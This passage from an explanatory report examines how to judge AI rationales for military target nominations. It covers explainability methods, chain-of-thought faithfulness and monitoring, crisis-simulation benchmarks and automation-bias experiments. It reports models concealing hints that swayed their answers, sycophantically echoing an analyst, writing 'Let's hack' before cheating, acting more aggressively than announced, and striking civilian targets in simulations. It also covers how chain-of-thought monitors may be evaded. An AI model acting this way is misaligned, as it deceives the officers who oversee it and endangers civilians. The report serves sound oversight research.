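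A tester could check whether rewording changes the system's answer by asking whether Warehouse 14 belongs on the target list and then, in a fresh session, whether it should stay off. If the system says yes to both, it has contradicted itself. Consistent answers prove less than a contradiction does, because a system that relies on a wrong database entry may give the same wrong answer however anyone phrases the question.

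### Warehouse 14, step by step

A structured version of the same rationale could look like this.

| Step | Basis and date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The building held ammunition | One informant's report, **nine years old**; another agency's four-year-old record copies it | Information |
| 2. It holds ammunition now | None | Assumption that its use has not changed |
| 3. It has a fence, a loading bay and regular truck traffic | Satellite images from the past week | Information |
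| 4. The ammunition is for the 3rd Brigade | The barracks are four kilometres away | Judgment |
| 5. Destroying the building would limit the brigade's artillery | Steps 2 and 4 | Judgment |
| 6. No protected sites lie within 300 metres | No-strike list, checked today | Information |

The second step is the weak one. The fluent version combined the old report with the new images, so new evidence of trucks seemed to confirm an outdated claim about ammunition. Its "multiple sources" were one informant's report and a copy of it.

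The structured version would also have to state the rule and apply it. Article 52 requires that the building make an effective contribution to military action and that destroying it offer a definite military advantage. Both conditions depend on what is inside today, which nobody has established. The images show no guards and none of the earth banks that often surround ammunition stores, which counts against the recommendation. The obvious alternative is that the building is an ordinary depot. A picture of the trucks unloading furniture would overturn the recommendation, while one of shells on the loading bay would strongly support it.

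Some invented figures show how little the images add. Suppose 40 percent of buildings that held ammunition nine years ago still do, and the rest are now ordinary warehouses. Suppose also that 90 percent of ammunition stores and 80 percent of ordinary warehouses have a fence and trucks. Of 100 such buildings, 36 of the 40 ammunition stores and 48 of the 60 warehouses would have both. A building with a fence and trucks is therefore an ammunition store in 36 cases out of 84, or about 43 percent. The images have raised the estimate by three percentage points, and 43 percent counts as "unlikely" under Directive 203.

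This version is the more coherent of the two. It supports asking for a closer look at what the trucks carry, but it does not support a strike.

### Coherent, correct and faithful

A coherent rationale can still be wrong. Suppose the enemy had soldiers carry empty shell crates into Warehouse 14 last night and faked a call about an ammunition delivery. The rationale could cite drone video of the soldiers and an intercept of the call as independent evidence, with dates, and include an assessment that a decoy is improbable.

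Conversely, the fluent rationale could be right by luck. If Warehouse 14 does hold ammunition, the conclusion is correct but the reasons are still poor. An officer who judges the system only by results might then trust the next rationale of the same kind.

A rationale can also be coherent and correct without being faithful to how the system chose the target. The system might have picked the building because it resembled targets on an old strike list, and the language model might then have built a sound argument from the drone video and the call. If the officer can check each step against independent evidence, she can verify the target without knowing why the system chose it. Faithfulness matters more when she cannot check a step herself or wants to predict where the system will go wrong next.

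Conversely, a rationale can be faithful without being coherent. Suppose the system truthfully reports that it flagged the building for its blue roof, because most of the ammunition stores in its training images had blue roofs. That's a terrible reason to bomb a building, so the officer is better off knowing that the system relied on it.

### What each technique can show

Feature attribution measures how much each part of the input contributed to the output. For images, the result is often a heat map. One method, RISE, repeatedly hides random parts of a picture and records how the classifier's score changes. The parts that affect the score most show up as hot spots.

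*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper from HENSOLDT, a German sensor maker, and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes a classifier applied to a picture of a whaling ship. The classifier assigned 28 percent to "training ship", a fairly civilian class, and 20 percent to "patrol boat", a military one. The heat map for "patrol boat" highlighted the bow. In the paper's scenario, a submarine officer zooms in there, recognises a whaling harpoon and concludes that the vessel is civilian. The picture was chosen as a demonstration, so it does not show how often heat maps help. The officer also had to recognise the harpoon from her own knowledge, because the map only showed her where to look.

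A method called SHAP divides the score among inputs such as speed or database records. It compares the score with and without each input, in every combination of the others, and takes a weighted average of the differences. Suppose the score for Warehouse 14 depends on two inputs, the database entry and the trucks. The score is 0.10 with neither, 0.55 with the entry alone, 0.25 with the trucks alone and 0.80 with both. Adding the entry raises the score by 0.45 without the trucks and by 0.55 with them, so its share is 0.50. The trucks' share, calculated the same way, is 0.20.

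This would show that the entry counted for more than the trucks, which the fluent rationale obscured. But a bar labelled "database entry, 0.50" does not explain how the entry supports the recommendation, and it shows the entry's age only if a designer thought to include it.

Counterfactual explanations come closer to the reversal test. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed them in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). A program searches for the smallest change to the input that changes the output. Suppose the system nominates every building that scores above 0.50. Deleting the entry lowers Warehouse 14's score to 0.25 and takes it off the list, while deleting the trucks leaves it at 0.55, so the nomination depends on the nine-year-old report.

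However, many different changes can flip a result, and some are useless to an officer, such as moving the building 200 metres north. The method also shows what would change the system's output, which may differ from what should change it. The officer would also want to know if adding children to the picture left the score at 0.80.

Rule-based systems are best suited to the tests of inference and rule. People write facts and rules into a knowledge base, and a reasoning engine applies the rules to the facts. Hagos and Rawat (2024) explain in *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications* that explicit rules make it relatively easy to see why the system drew a conclusion. Neural networks are harder to inspect but much better at recognising a building in an image. Neuro-symbolic systems combine the two. In Hagos and Rawat's general formula, the network turns its weighted inputs into a value, *f*,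 and another function, *g*, combines this value with a rule, *z*, to produce the output *g(f, z)*. In a simple version, the network labels the building, and the rules determine what follows from the label.

*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes Athena AI, an Australian targeting tool with an image classifier that looks for signs of surrender, injuries, protected symbols and non-combatants. The developers combined the classifier with a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which they review every six months. The tool alerts the operator to anything she is not allowed to attack. It also shows her the logic behind a decision, such as the probability of blast damage and the AI's confidence. Some of the paper's authors built the system, and further testing was still to come when they wrote.

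Even good rules can only be applied to the label the network produces. If the network mislabels a furniture depot as an ammunition store, each later step may follow logically from that mistake.

Formal argument graphs deal with contrary evidence. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung showed how to calculate which arguments in a dispute can be accepted. Each argument is a point on a graph, and an arrow means that one argument attacks another. In the most cautious version, a program accepts every argument that nothing attacks and rejects whatever those arguments attack. It then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats the process until nothing changes.

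Argument A is that Warehouse 14 holds ammunition because an informant reported it. Argument B is that the report is nine years old and the building's use may have changed. B attacks A, and nothing attacks B, so the system rejects A. If a new image shows shells on the loading bay, that becomes argument C, which attacks B, so the system accepts A again. An officer can see what the conclusion depends on. But if nobody enters B, the system accepts A despite the report's age. The basic method also doesn't include likelihoods, although later versions add weights.

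Language models can write a rationale with a citation after every claim. Typically, software retrieves documents from a database, and the model then uses them to write the rationale. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB imagine an assistant of this kind that tells an operator that an armoured vehicle is not an eligible target because it has stopped near a school. They warn that outdated or incorrect documents could lead to inappropriate suggestions.

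A language model is the only one of these techniques that can attempt all seven tests by itself, because it can easily write about alternatives and about facts that would reverse its recommendation. But it can also cite a real document that does not support the claim, or write "90 percent" without having calculated anything. Someone has to read the cited documents and run the same case several times in different words.

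In *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026) suggest measuring part of this for Brazil's armed forces by the share of recommendations that arrive with a complete chain of evidence back to the sources. A complete chain that ended in a nine-year-old report would still count as a success. They would measure the quality of the recommendations separately, by comparing them with courses of action chosen by experts. They have not built a prototype.

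The ratings below follow from how the techniques work and do not come from a trial.

| Technique | Tests it can help to meet | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps and feature attribution | Sourcing, by pointing to the input that mattered | Gives no argument and applies no rule |
| Counterfactual explanations | Reversal | Shows what would change the output, not what should |
| Rule-based and neuro-symbolic systems | Inference, rule and rewording | Depends on the facts or labels it receives |
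| Formal argument graphs | Inference, contrary evidence and reversal | Misses objections that nobody enters |
| Language model with citations | All seven, on paper | Someone must check whether the text is true |

A sensible design would combine several of them. The language model could draft the argument, and a rule engine could check that no legal element was missing. The dates should come straight from the database so that the model can't rewrite "nine years ago" as "previously".

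### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a set of slides by the programme's first manager, lists questions that users have about such systems, including "Why did you do that?", "Why not something else?" and "When do you fail?" To answer "Why not something else?", a system would have to address the alternatives, not just list the reasons for its recommendation.

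Eleven teams built explainable systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. DARPA had planned to test the systems on a common set of problems but let the teams work on many different ones, which made their results harder to compare. The psychology team produced useful descriptions of how people understand explanations but could not turn them into a computer model to predict which explanations work. DARPA had also assumed that the most accurate systems would be the hardest to explain, but some teams found that training a system to explain itself could make it more accurate.

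About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, according to 2021 slides published by the National Academies. They preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that preference does not show that they noticed more mistakes. Burnett (2021) reports that one group compared four combinations of explanations and found that none was clearly best. At the end of the programme, DARPA released a public toolkit and concluded that no single kind of explanation suits every user.

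DARPA followed its earlier programme with one called Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, which tries to build explicit reasoning into a system instead of explaining a neural network afterwards. Meanwhile, language models came into wide use, and people grew used to software that gives its reasons in ordinary prose. Most of the techniques from the earlier programme were for other kinds of AI, such as image classifiers, so they don't show how to check a written argument.

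### Could human officers meet these tests?

Few officers could explain every decision this thoroughly. A commander may refuse a target because something about it feels wrong, and she may be right. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued that people often demand better explanations from algorithms than from one another. The Cipher Brief says that Directive 203 suits a time of scarce data and long written reports. An army that insisted on all seven tests for every nomination might also replace a fairly accurate system with slower staff who make more mistakes.

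The software should be compared to the analysts who prepare a target, not to a commander acting on a hunch, because the analysts' work is much closer to what it does. Under Directive 203, intelligence analysts are already expected to describe their sources and state their assumptions. A hunch that stops a strike also needs less justification than one that starts it, since the law requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt.

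Some of the tests are easy for software to pass. An analyst might need an hour to find and record the date of every source, but a program can print dates already in the database. Colleagues can also question an analyst, and over the years they learn how often she is right when she says "probably". They have no such record for a language model that replaced another one last month.

The objection is stronger when time is short, because an officer can't read a six-row table while a missile is on its way. ODNI partly allows for this by letting agencies apply the standards in a way that fits a product's purpose and timeline. For urgent decisions, testers would have to do most of the checking in advance, and the officer would rely on the system's record in similar cases.

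Warehouse 14 isn't urgent, and even a crowded screen has room for one line giving the weakest point in the case: "Ammunition last reported nine years ago. No later evidence of contents."

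## Does the stated reasoning show how the system reached its recommendation?

A rationale for Warehouse 14 could be fully coherent and still leave out what made the system choose the building. Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from language models. They write their reasons in ordinary prose, so researchers can change what a model reads and see whether its reasons change too. In these tests, models often leave out something that changed their answer, though the rate varies widely between models.

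### Why the text and the cause can differ

A language model produces text piece by piece, each time calculating what is likely to come next. The calculation is a long series of numerical operations, and it leaves no record in words. If an officer asks why the model recommended a strike, it generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text. The explanation may accurately describe the calculation that led to the recommendation, but nothing in the process guarantees that.

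Training doesn't guarantee that a model's stated reasoning shows how it reached its recommendation. A model first learns to predict text that people wrote, which includes many tidy explanations. Developers then reward it for answers that human raters like. Raters can tell whether an explanation sounds reasonable, but not whether it describes how the model produced its answer.

Newer "reasoning models" write working text, called a chain of thought, before their final answer. The model reads this text as it continues, so the text can affect the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers mostly reward these models for correct final answers. The chain of thought is therefore under less pressure to look good, but the model also gets no reward for describing its reasons accurately.

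A system like Maven may also use one program to make a recommendation and another to explain it. If image-recognition software nominates a building and a language model writes up the case, the stated reasons are guesses unless the model was given a record of what the image-recognition software relied on.

### The hint test

Researchers usually can't tell what caused a model's answer, so they plant a cause and see whether the model mentions it. The standard test has four steps:

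1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is C."
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, because the hint probably caused the switch.
4. Read the model's reasoning in those cases and count how often it mentions the hint.

If the model switches 200 times and its explanations mention the hint in 50 of those cases, its acknowledgment rate is 25 percent. The other 150 explanations give some other reason for choosing C.

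Miles Turpin and colleagues used an early version of this test in 2023. In one variant, they gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always A. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that influences like this systematically changed the models' answers without appearing in their explanations.

Anthropic tested reasoning models in 2025 by giving them six types of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25 percent of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

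Young then ran the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 exam questions and 41,832 runs. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Rates also varied with the type of hint. Models acknowledged "sycophancy" hints, which suggest someone favours a particular answer, 53.9 percent of the time.

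Such hints could easily occur in a headquarters. Suppose an analyst types, "We think the building on the river road is the brigade's ammunition store. Do you agree?" The model agrees and writes a paragraph about trucks and fences. A superior reading it thinks the analyst and the model reached the same view separately, when the model may only have repeated the analyst's view.

In a keyword count, Young found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' working text but only about 28.6 percent of their final answers. He suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the working. Under either explanation, an officer who receives only the final rationale could miss a warning that was in the working text.

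These rates are rough. Young reports that three automated ways of judging the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little. The test also covers only the causes that researchers plant. A model that mentions a hint may still misdescribe how much the hint affected its answer.

Another method is to cut the chain of thought short or insert a mistake into it. If the answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on the text. Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 and found that reliance on the text varied substantially between tasks. Passing this test on exam questions is therefore weak evidence that the same model would rely on its stated reasoning when nominating a target.

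### Can a monitor use the chain of thought?

A chain of thought can be useful even if it is incomplete. Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute, propose having an automated monitor read it and flag anything suspicious for blocking or closer review.

They give two reasons why this could work. First, a model can do only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces the next piece of text, so on hard problems it has to write out some of its working. Second, models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. In tests, some models wrote "Let's hack" before cheating.

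The first reason may not help much with target nominations. A model can give too much weight to an old database entry without a long calculation, and its working text may show no trace of the error. The working text for a plan of forty coordinated strikes would probably show more of the model's reasoning.

An alarm from a monitor is also stronger evidence than the absence of one. If the working text contains "the entry is old, but the user wants the list by noon" (an invented line), someone should stop the nomination. But the nomination could still rest on an old entry even when no such line appears. Korbak and colleagues likewise warn against drawing a false sense of safety from monitoring.

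They also think the opportunity is fragile. More training that rewards only final answers could make the written reasoning drift from readable English. If developers reward the reasoning for looking proper, it may become a less accurate guide to how the model decides. Some experimental models do much of their reasoning in numbers and might not need to write it out at all.

Measurements so far have been fairly encouraging. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes measuring legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Several leading models scored high on both, but the tests did not include models trying to evade a monitor. OpenAI researchers reported in December 2025 that most leading models were fairly but not perfectly easy to monitor, and that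 longer chains of thought generally made monitoring easier.

In September 2026, however, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its new model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. An army that tested a monitor on one model therefore can't assume the monitor will work as well on the next, and the models inside Maven have already changed at least once.

### Language models in crisis simulations

The main published tests of language models in military settings mostly record what the models choose. They provide less evidence about whether the models' stated reasons are true, but they do show how misleading a single rationale can be.

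In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to advise an American president in a crisis over Taiwan. They asked each model the same question 20 times and scored how much the answers differed in meaning. All five models gave inconsistent advice, and some pairs of answers had almost nothing in common. The researchers then turned off the random element in how the models choose words and reworded the question without changing its meaning. For most of the models, rewording could change the advice even more than the random element had.

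Later models still have this problem. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. (This is Benjamin Jensen of CSIS, not the law professor quoted earlier.) The researchers wrote 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, varied the country and wording to make 9,514 prompts, and ran each prompt five times on every model, shuffling the order of the options. In the escalation scenarios, a model could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force.

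All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, with agreement ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. On 24 percent of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Nearly all of these nuclear choices were threats, and each model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its responses.

Each response came with a short rationale. Inconsistent answers don't prove that any of these rationales was unfaithful, because a model may have followed different reasoning in different runs and reported it correctly each time. But an officer who asks only once sees one argument for one option, and can't tell from it that another run might have produced an equally coherent argument for the opposite. Consistent answers aren't necessarily sound either. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation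 scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

The models' recommendations also varied with the country they were advising. In otherwise identical scenarios, they chose a nuclear option in an average of 31 percent of responses for North Korea and about 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this difference may be sound strategy, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. In a sample they reviewed by hand, a quarter of the responses advising China cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. It is unclear whether the policy changed those answers, because the researchers didn't test the models with it removed.

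*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) came closer to testing stated reasons. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders in 21 nuclear crisis games. On each turn, a model wrote a private assessment, predicted its opponent's move, announced its own intention, and chose an action that could differ from the announcement. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time when the stakes were low. Once a game reached nuclear levels, Claude usually acted more aggressively than it had announced.

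The game allowed bluffing, so this doesn't show that a model would mislead the officer it works for. The private assessments are more revealing. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and then threatened a strategic nuclear attack on the same turn. A reader who saw only that statement would have expected caution.

GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of those with one, although the deadline games also had different storylines. Payne treats the private assessments as a fairly direct view of how the models reason. The hint tests suggest more caution, because a private assessment is also generated text and may leave out the real reason for the move.

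### Do the models respect the law of war?

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated conflicts run with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each run, a single model played six countries over 14 turns, and each country picked three actions per turn from a list of 30. Gemini struck at least one purely civilian target, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, in 16.7 percent of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third, and LLaMA in 66.7 percent. Strikes made up half of the available actions, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. He asked the models for their reasoning on every turn but left analysis of it for future research, so the study doesn't show what reasons they gave for striking a hospital.

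*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. The models wrote their own plans, and other models scored the plans against checklists written by military law experts. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92 percent of the checks, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85 percent. Three small models that can run on a laptop complied in 31 to 38.5 percent.

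These figures look better than Drinkall's, but the two tests are too different to show how much the models improved. Three of the nine tested models also acted as judges. On a sample of 27 scenarios, these judges agreed with human experts in 85 to 93 percent of cases, so their errors could be about as large as the gaps between the best models.

Li and colleagues also switched on a reasoning mode in the five models that had one. Compliance rose by 3.8 percentage points on average. The written steps often included a check for protected sites, so the reasoning probably had some effect on the decisions. But this doesn't show that the text included everything that influenced them, and some of the gain may have come from letting the models compute for longer.

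Conflicting evidence caused more trouble. When the researchers replaced 40 percent of the tactical details with contradictory reports, Claude Opus 4.6's decision-quality score fell from 0.84 to 0.48. The models tended to follow one line of intelligence and ignore the rest. A rationale based on that selection could read very well because it would omit the contradiction.

### People misreport their reasons too

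In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't report what influenced them. *I, Black Box* (Kovite 2019) describes one of their experiments. People who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent. When asked why, they gave reasons like "I like the Tide box", and none mentioned the word pair.

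In a later experiment on choice blindness, people picked the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Kovite reports that they noticed the switch only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise, they readily explained why they preferred the face they had rejected, citing its earrings, for instance.

Soldiers' explanations can be just as poor. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing about 40 people. The crew had mistaken it for a nearby Taliban building. Before the attack, someone on board asked whether the people outside might be civilians. Someone on the ground replied that the Taliban held the compound, so the people there were hostile, but this assumed what the crew member was questioning.

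Kovite, a military lawyer, wrote in 2019, before today's chatbots, that a machine would be unlikely to reason in such a circle and that AI able to explain itself could become easier to correct than people are. The first claim now looks doubtful, given how models handled contradictory reports in *WARBENCH*. The second is stronger, because a tester can run the same model a thousand times with a hint and a thousand times without it, starting afresh each time, whereas an officer would remember the question.

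An army that required perfectly faithful explanations would therefore hold software to a standard its own staff cannot meet, so perhaps it should require something else.

### When a checkable justification is enough

In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. He later gave several reasons, including that a real attack was unlikely to consist of only five missiles and that ground radars had not confirmed the launch. He also said that he had "a funny feeling in my gut", and Kovite suspects that he relied mostly on that feeling. But someone else could have checked the radars, and if they showed nothing, that was a good reason to doubt the alarm, however Petrov reached his judgment.

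Philosophers of science have long made a similar distinction. In 1938 Hans Reichenbach separated how a scientist comes to think of a theory, perhaps through a dream or a lucky guess, from whether the evidence supports it. The test under Article 52 is similar because it depends on what a building is used for, not on what first made someone suspicious of it.

Suppose a model nominates a depot only because an analyst hinted at it, but its rationale cites drone video from this morning that shows men unloading shells. The officer opens the video, confirms the time and place, and sees the shells. A separate agency's informant also reports ammunition there. She now has good grounds for treating the depot as a military target, and the rationale has done no harm even though it misstated why the model chose the depot. This also partly answers the philosophers who want killing in war to be done for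 the right reasons, because the officer can act on reasons she has checked herself.

The argument works here because she can open the evidence and judge it herself, and because the informant's report did not come to her through the model. Many rationales won't meet those conditions.

### When the cause matters

The first problem is that a model can select which evidence it cites. Suppose it has access to 40 independent reports about a furniture depot, and each report has a 10 percent chance of wrongly calling the depot an ammunition store, so on average four will. After an analyst's hint, the model cites those four and ignores the other 36. The officer opens all four and finds them genuine, correctly dated and accurately quoted.

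If someone had picked four reports at random, the chance of all four being wrong in this way would be 1 in 10,000, so the four reports would be strong evidence of ammunition. But the chance of finding at least four such reports among 40 is about 58 percent. The four citations are therefore very weak evidence until the officer knows how many reports the model passed over.

She needs the other 36 reports, or at least a log of what the model searched; checking each citation more carefully wouldn't help her. Ordinary software can keep that log, so she wouldn't have to rely on the model's own account. The log would show which reports the model retrieved, but not how much each one affected the recommendation.

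The second problem is that a rationale that doesn't show how the model reached its recommendation makes the next mistake harder to predict. Suppose a model's nominations follow the judgment of an experienced analyst whose notes are in the prompt, but its rationales cite truck traffic. An officer checks 30 nominations, finds them all correct, and concludes that the model is good at interpreting truck traffic. When the analyst goes on leave and a less careful colleague takes over, the nominations get worse, but the rationales still cite truck traffic and read as well as before. If the officer had known that the good record depended on the analyst, she would have started checking more closely on the day he left.

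An unfaithful rationale can also mislead the people who investigate a bad strike. If they believe the model recommended the target because of trucks, they may spend months improving how the software detects trucks. A better test is to delete the analyst's note and rerun the case several times, because the answers vary, to see whether the model still nominates the building.

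## How often do people catch a wrong recommendation, and do explanations help?

Researchers measure how often people catch wrong recommendations by giving them advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it. The rates vary widely. In one experiment, West Point cadets followed wrong advice from an AI about 8 percent of the time. In another, members of the public reversed their answer in two-thirds of the cases where a robot disagreed with them, even though it disagreed at random. Much of the gap probably comes from whether people had anything to check the advice against. Explanations seem to help when they make the advice easier to check, but otherwise they mostly make people more likely to agree with it.

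### The West Point experiment

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on military users. The researchers tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or under, all with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

Each person had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy by comparing its wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten real rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to look and some of the features partly or wholly hidden. They answered first, and in most rounds then received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, but its advice was right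 or wrong at random. The person could then keep the first answer or change it.

Kahn and colleagues counted mistakes only in the easier rounds, where a careful look at the guide could show whether the advice was right, and they left out the human analyst. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 percent), and civilians did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent). By the researchers' count, cadets rejected right advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 percent.

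### What the percentages count

The 3.9 percent is a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including the half or so in which the advice was right. The cadets made 20 mistakes in roughly 258 rounds with wrong advice, or about 8 percent, and the civilians made 143 in roughly 796, or 18 percent. Kahn and colleagues got almost the same figures, 8.3 and 18.2 percent, from a statistical model that covered only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and trust in it. The cadets made so few mistakes that their estimate is imprecise, with a range of about 4 to 12 percent.

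The figures for rejecting right advice are harder to interpret, because the researchers counted advice as followed only if the person switched to it. On that definition, the cadets "rejected" right advice in 229 of about 258 rounds, or nearly nine in ten. That rate is hard to believe unless the count includes cadets who already had the right answer. It probably does, because 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, four-ninths of them with AI advice, gives about 524 rounds. That is close to the 516 in the count, which therefore can't be limited to rounds in which the AI contradicted the cadet. So the 44 and 45 percent don't show that people rejected right advice nearly half the time. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

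Similarly, following 8 percent of the wrong advice doesn't mean catching the other 92 percent, because a cadet who misidentified the aircraft and then heard the AI agree had no reason to switch and ended up wrong. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77 percent of the time and civilians 52 percent, barely better than chance. If they did equally well in the real rounds, cadets would have caught about 69 percent of the wrong recommendations and civilians about 34 percent. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit, but they suggest that being good at the task matters at least as much as being willing to disagree with the AI.

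### Why did the cadets do better?

Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI and were more sceptical of the claim that it is more accurate than people. But after controlling for West Point attendance, neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice. The difference could come from military training in general, from the kind of person West Point admits, or from future army officers taking a test about enemy aircraft more seriously.

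The samples differ in other ways. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 volunteered, and they earned a little course credit. Men made up 72 percent of the cadets and 43 percent of the civilians, who came from nine countries. The surveys were also three years apart, and ChatGPT appeared between them. The researchers argue that the gap doesn't matter much because identifying an aircraft takes no technical knowledge, but people's expectations of an "AI algorithm" may well have changed.

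Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as "extensively tested" as when it was described as still in testing (8.5 percent against 4.6), while the label made almost no difference for civilians. Kahn and colleagues count this in the cadets' favour, since an officer should trust a tested system more. But the advice in this experiment was random under both labels, so the label was no guide to its quality. Relying on such a label is reasonable if it reflects the system's reliability, but an officer at a headquarters may have no way of knowing whether it does.

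The test was also very different from reviewing a target folder. The cadets had a picture and a guide that settled the question, whereas the officer in the earlier example had nothing on the screen to show that the warehouse held flour. And the test measured only one kind of mistake, following bad advice. It couldn't measure mistakes of omission, in which a system fails to raise an alarm and the person assumes that all is well. Something like that may have happened before the strike on the school in Minab, if staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence.

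### Does knowing about AI help?

The civilians came from a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the aircraft test to 9,000 adults. After AI advice, people with the least background in AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer, compared with 25 percent for people with some background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

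If these findings are right, a short course on AI could make officers more likely to defer to it, at least at first. That would be a problem for governments that have promised to train people against automation bias. But the study compared different people and didn't follow anyone through a course. It also counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so the curve shows how much people relied on the AI, not how many mistakes they caught. Hardly any participants were experts; only 25 got full marks on both questions that tested knowledge of AI.

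Skill at the task had a simpler effect. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 percent for those who got every round right. This makes sense, because people who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice.

### When people can't look again

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants received advice after the evidence had disappeared. They saw eight grey images in about five seconds, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded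 everyone that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had introduced itself as fallible.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58 percent of cases in the first experiment, which had 135 participants, and in 67 percent in the second, which had 423. These reversals made them much less accurate. In the first experiment, 72 percent of initial answers were right, compared with 54 percent of final answers when the robot disagreed. In the second, accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent. A humanlike body and manner made little difference, since people still changed their minds 65 percent of the time when a plain machine showed its verdict in a text box.

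Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and they are right, because the advice was worthless. But the participants had no way to find that out, because nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right. They were also unsure of themselves, with an average confidence of about 55 percent. If a participant who is right 72 percent of the time believes the robot is right 90 percent of the time, and the two err independently, the participant should expect the robot to be right in about 78 percent of their disagreements, so switching would seem the better choice. The participants' error was to assume that the robot was good at the task. Those who rated it as more intelligent were more likely to switch to its answer.

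This is much closer than the aircraft test to the position of an officer who sees a label and a score. If she can't open the evidence, she can only weigh her own hunch against the system's reputation, and people often give the system too much credit. *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2020 experiment in which participants had to say which of several people was a terrorist. Almost nobody who worked unaided chose person C. When the experimenters said that an AI had named C, 35 percent chose C, and some said they did so because AI doesn't make mistakes.

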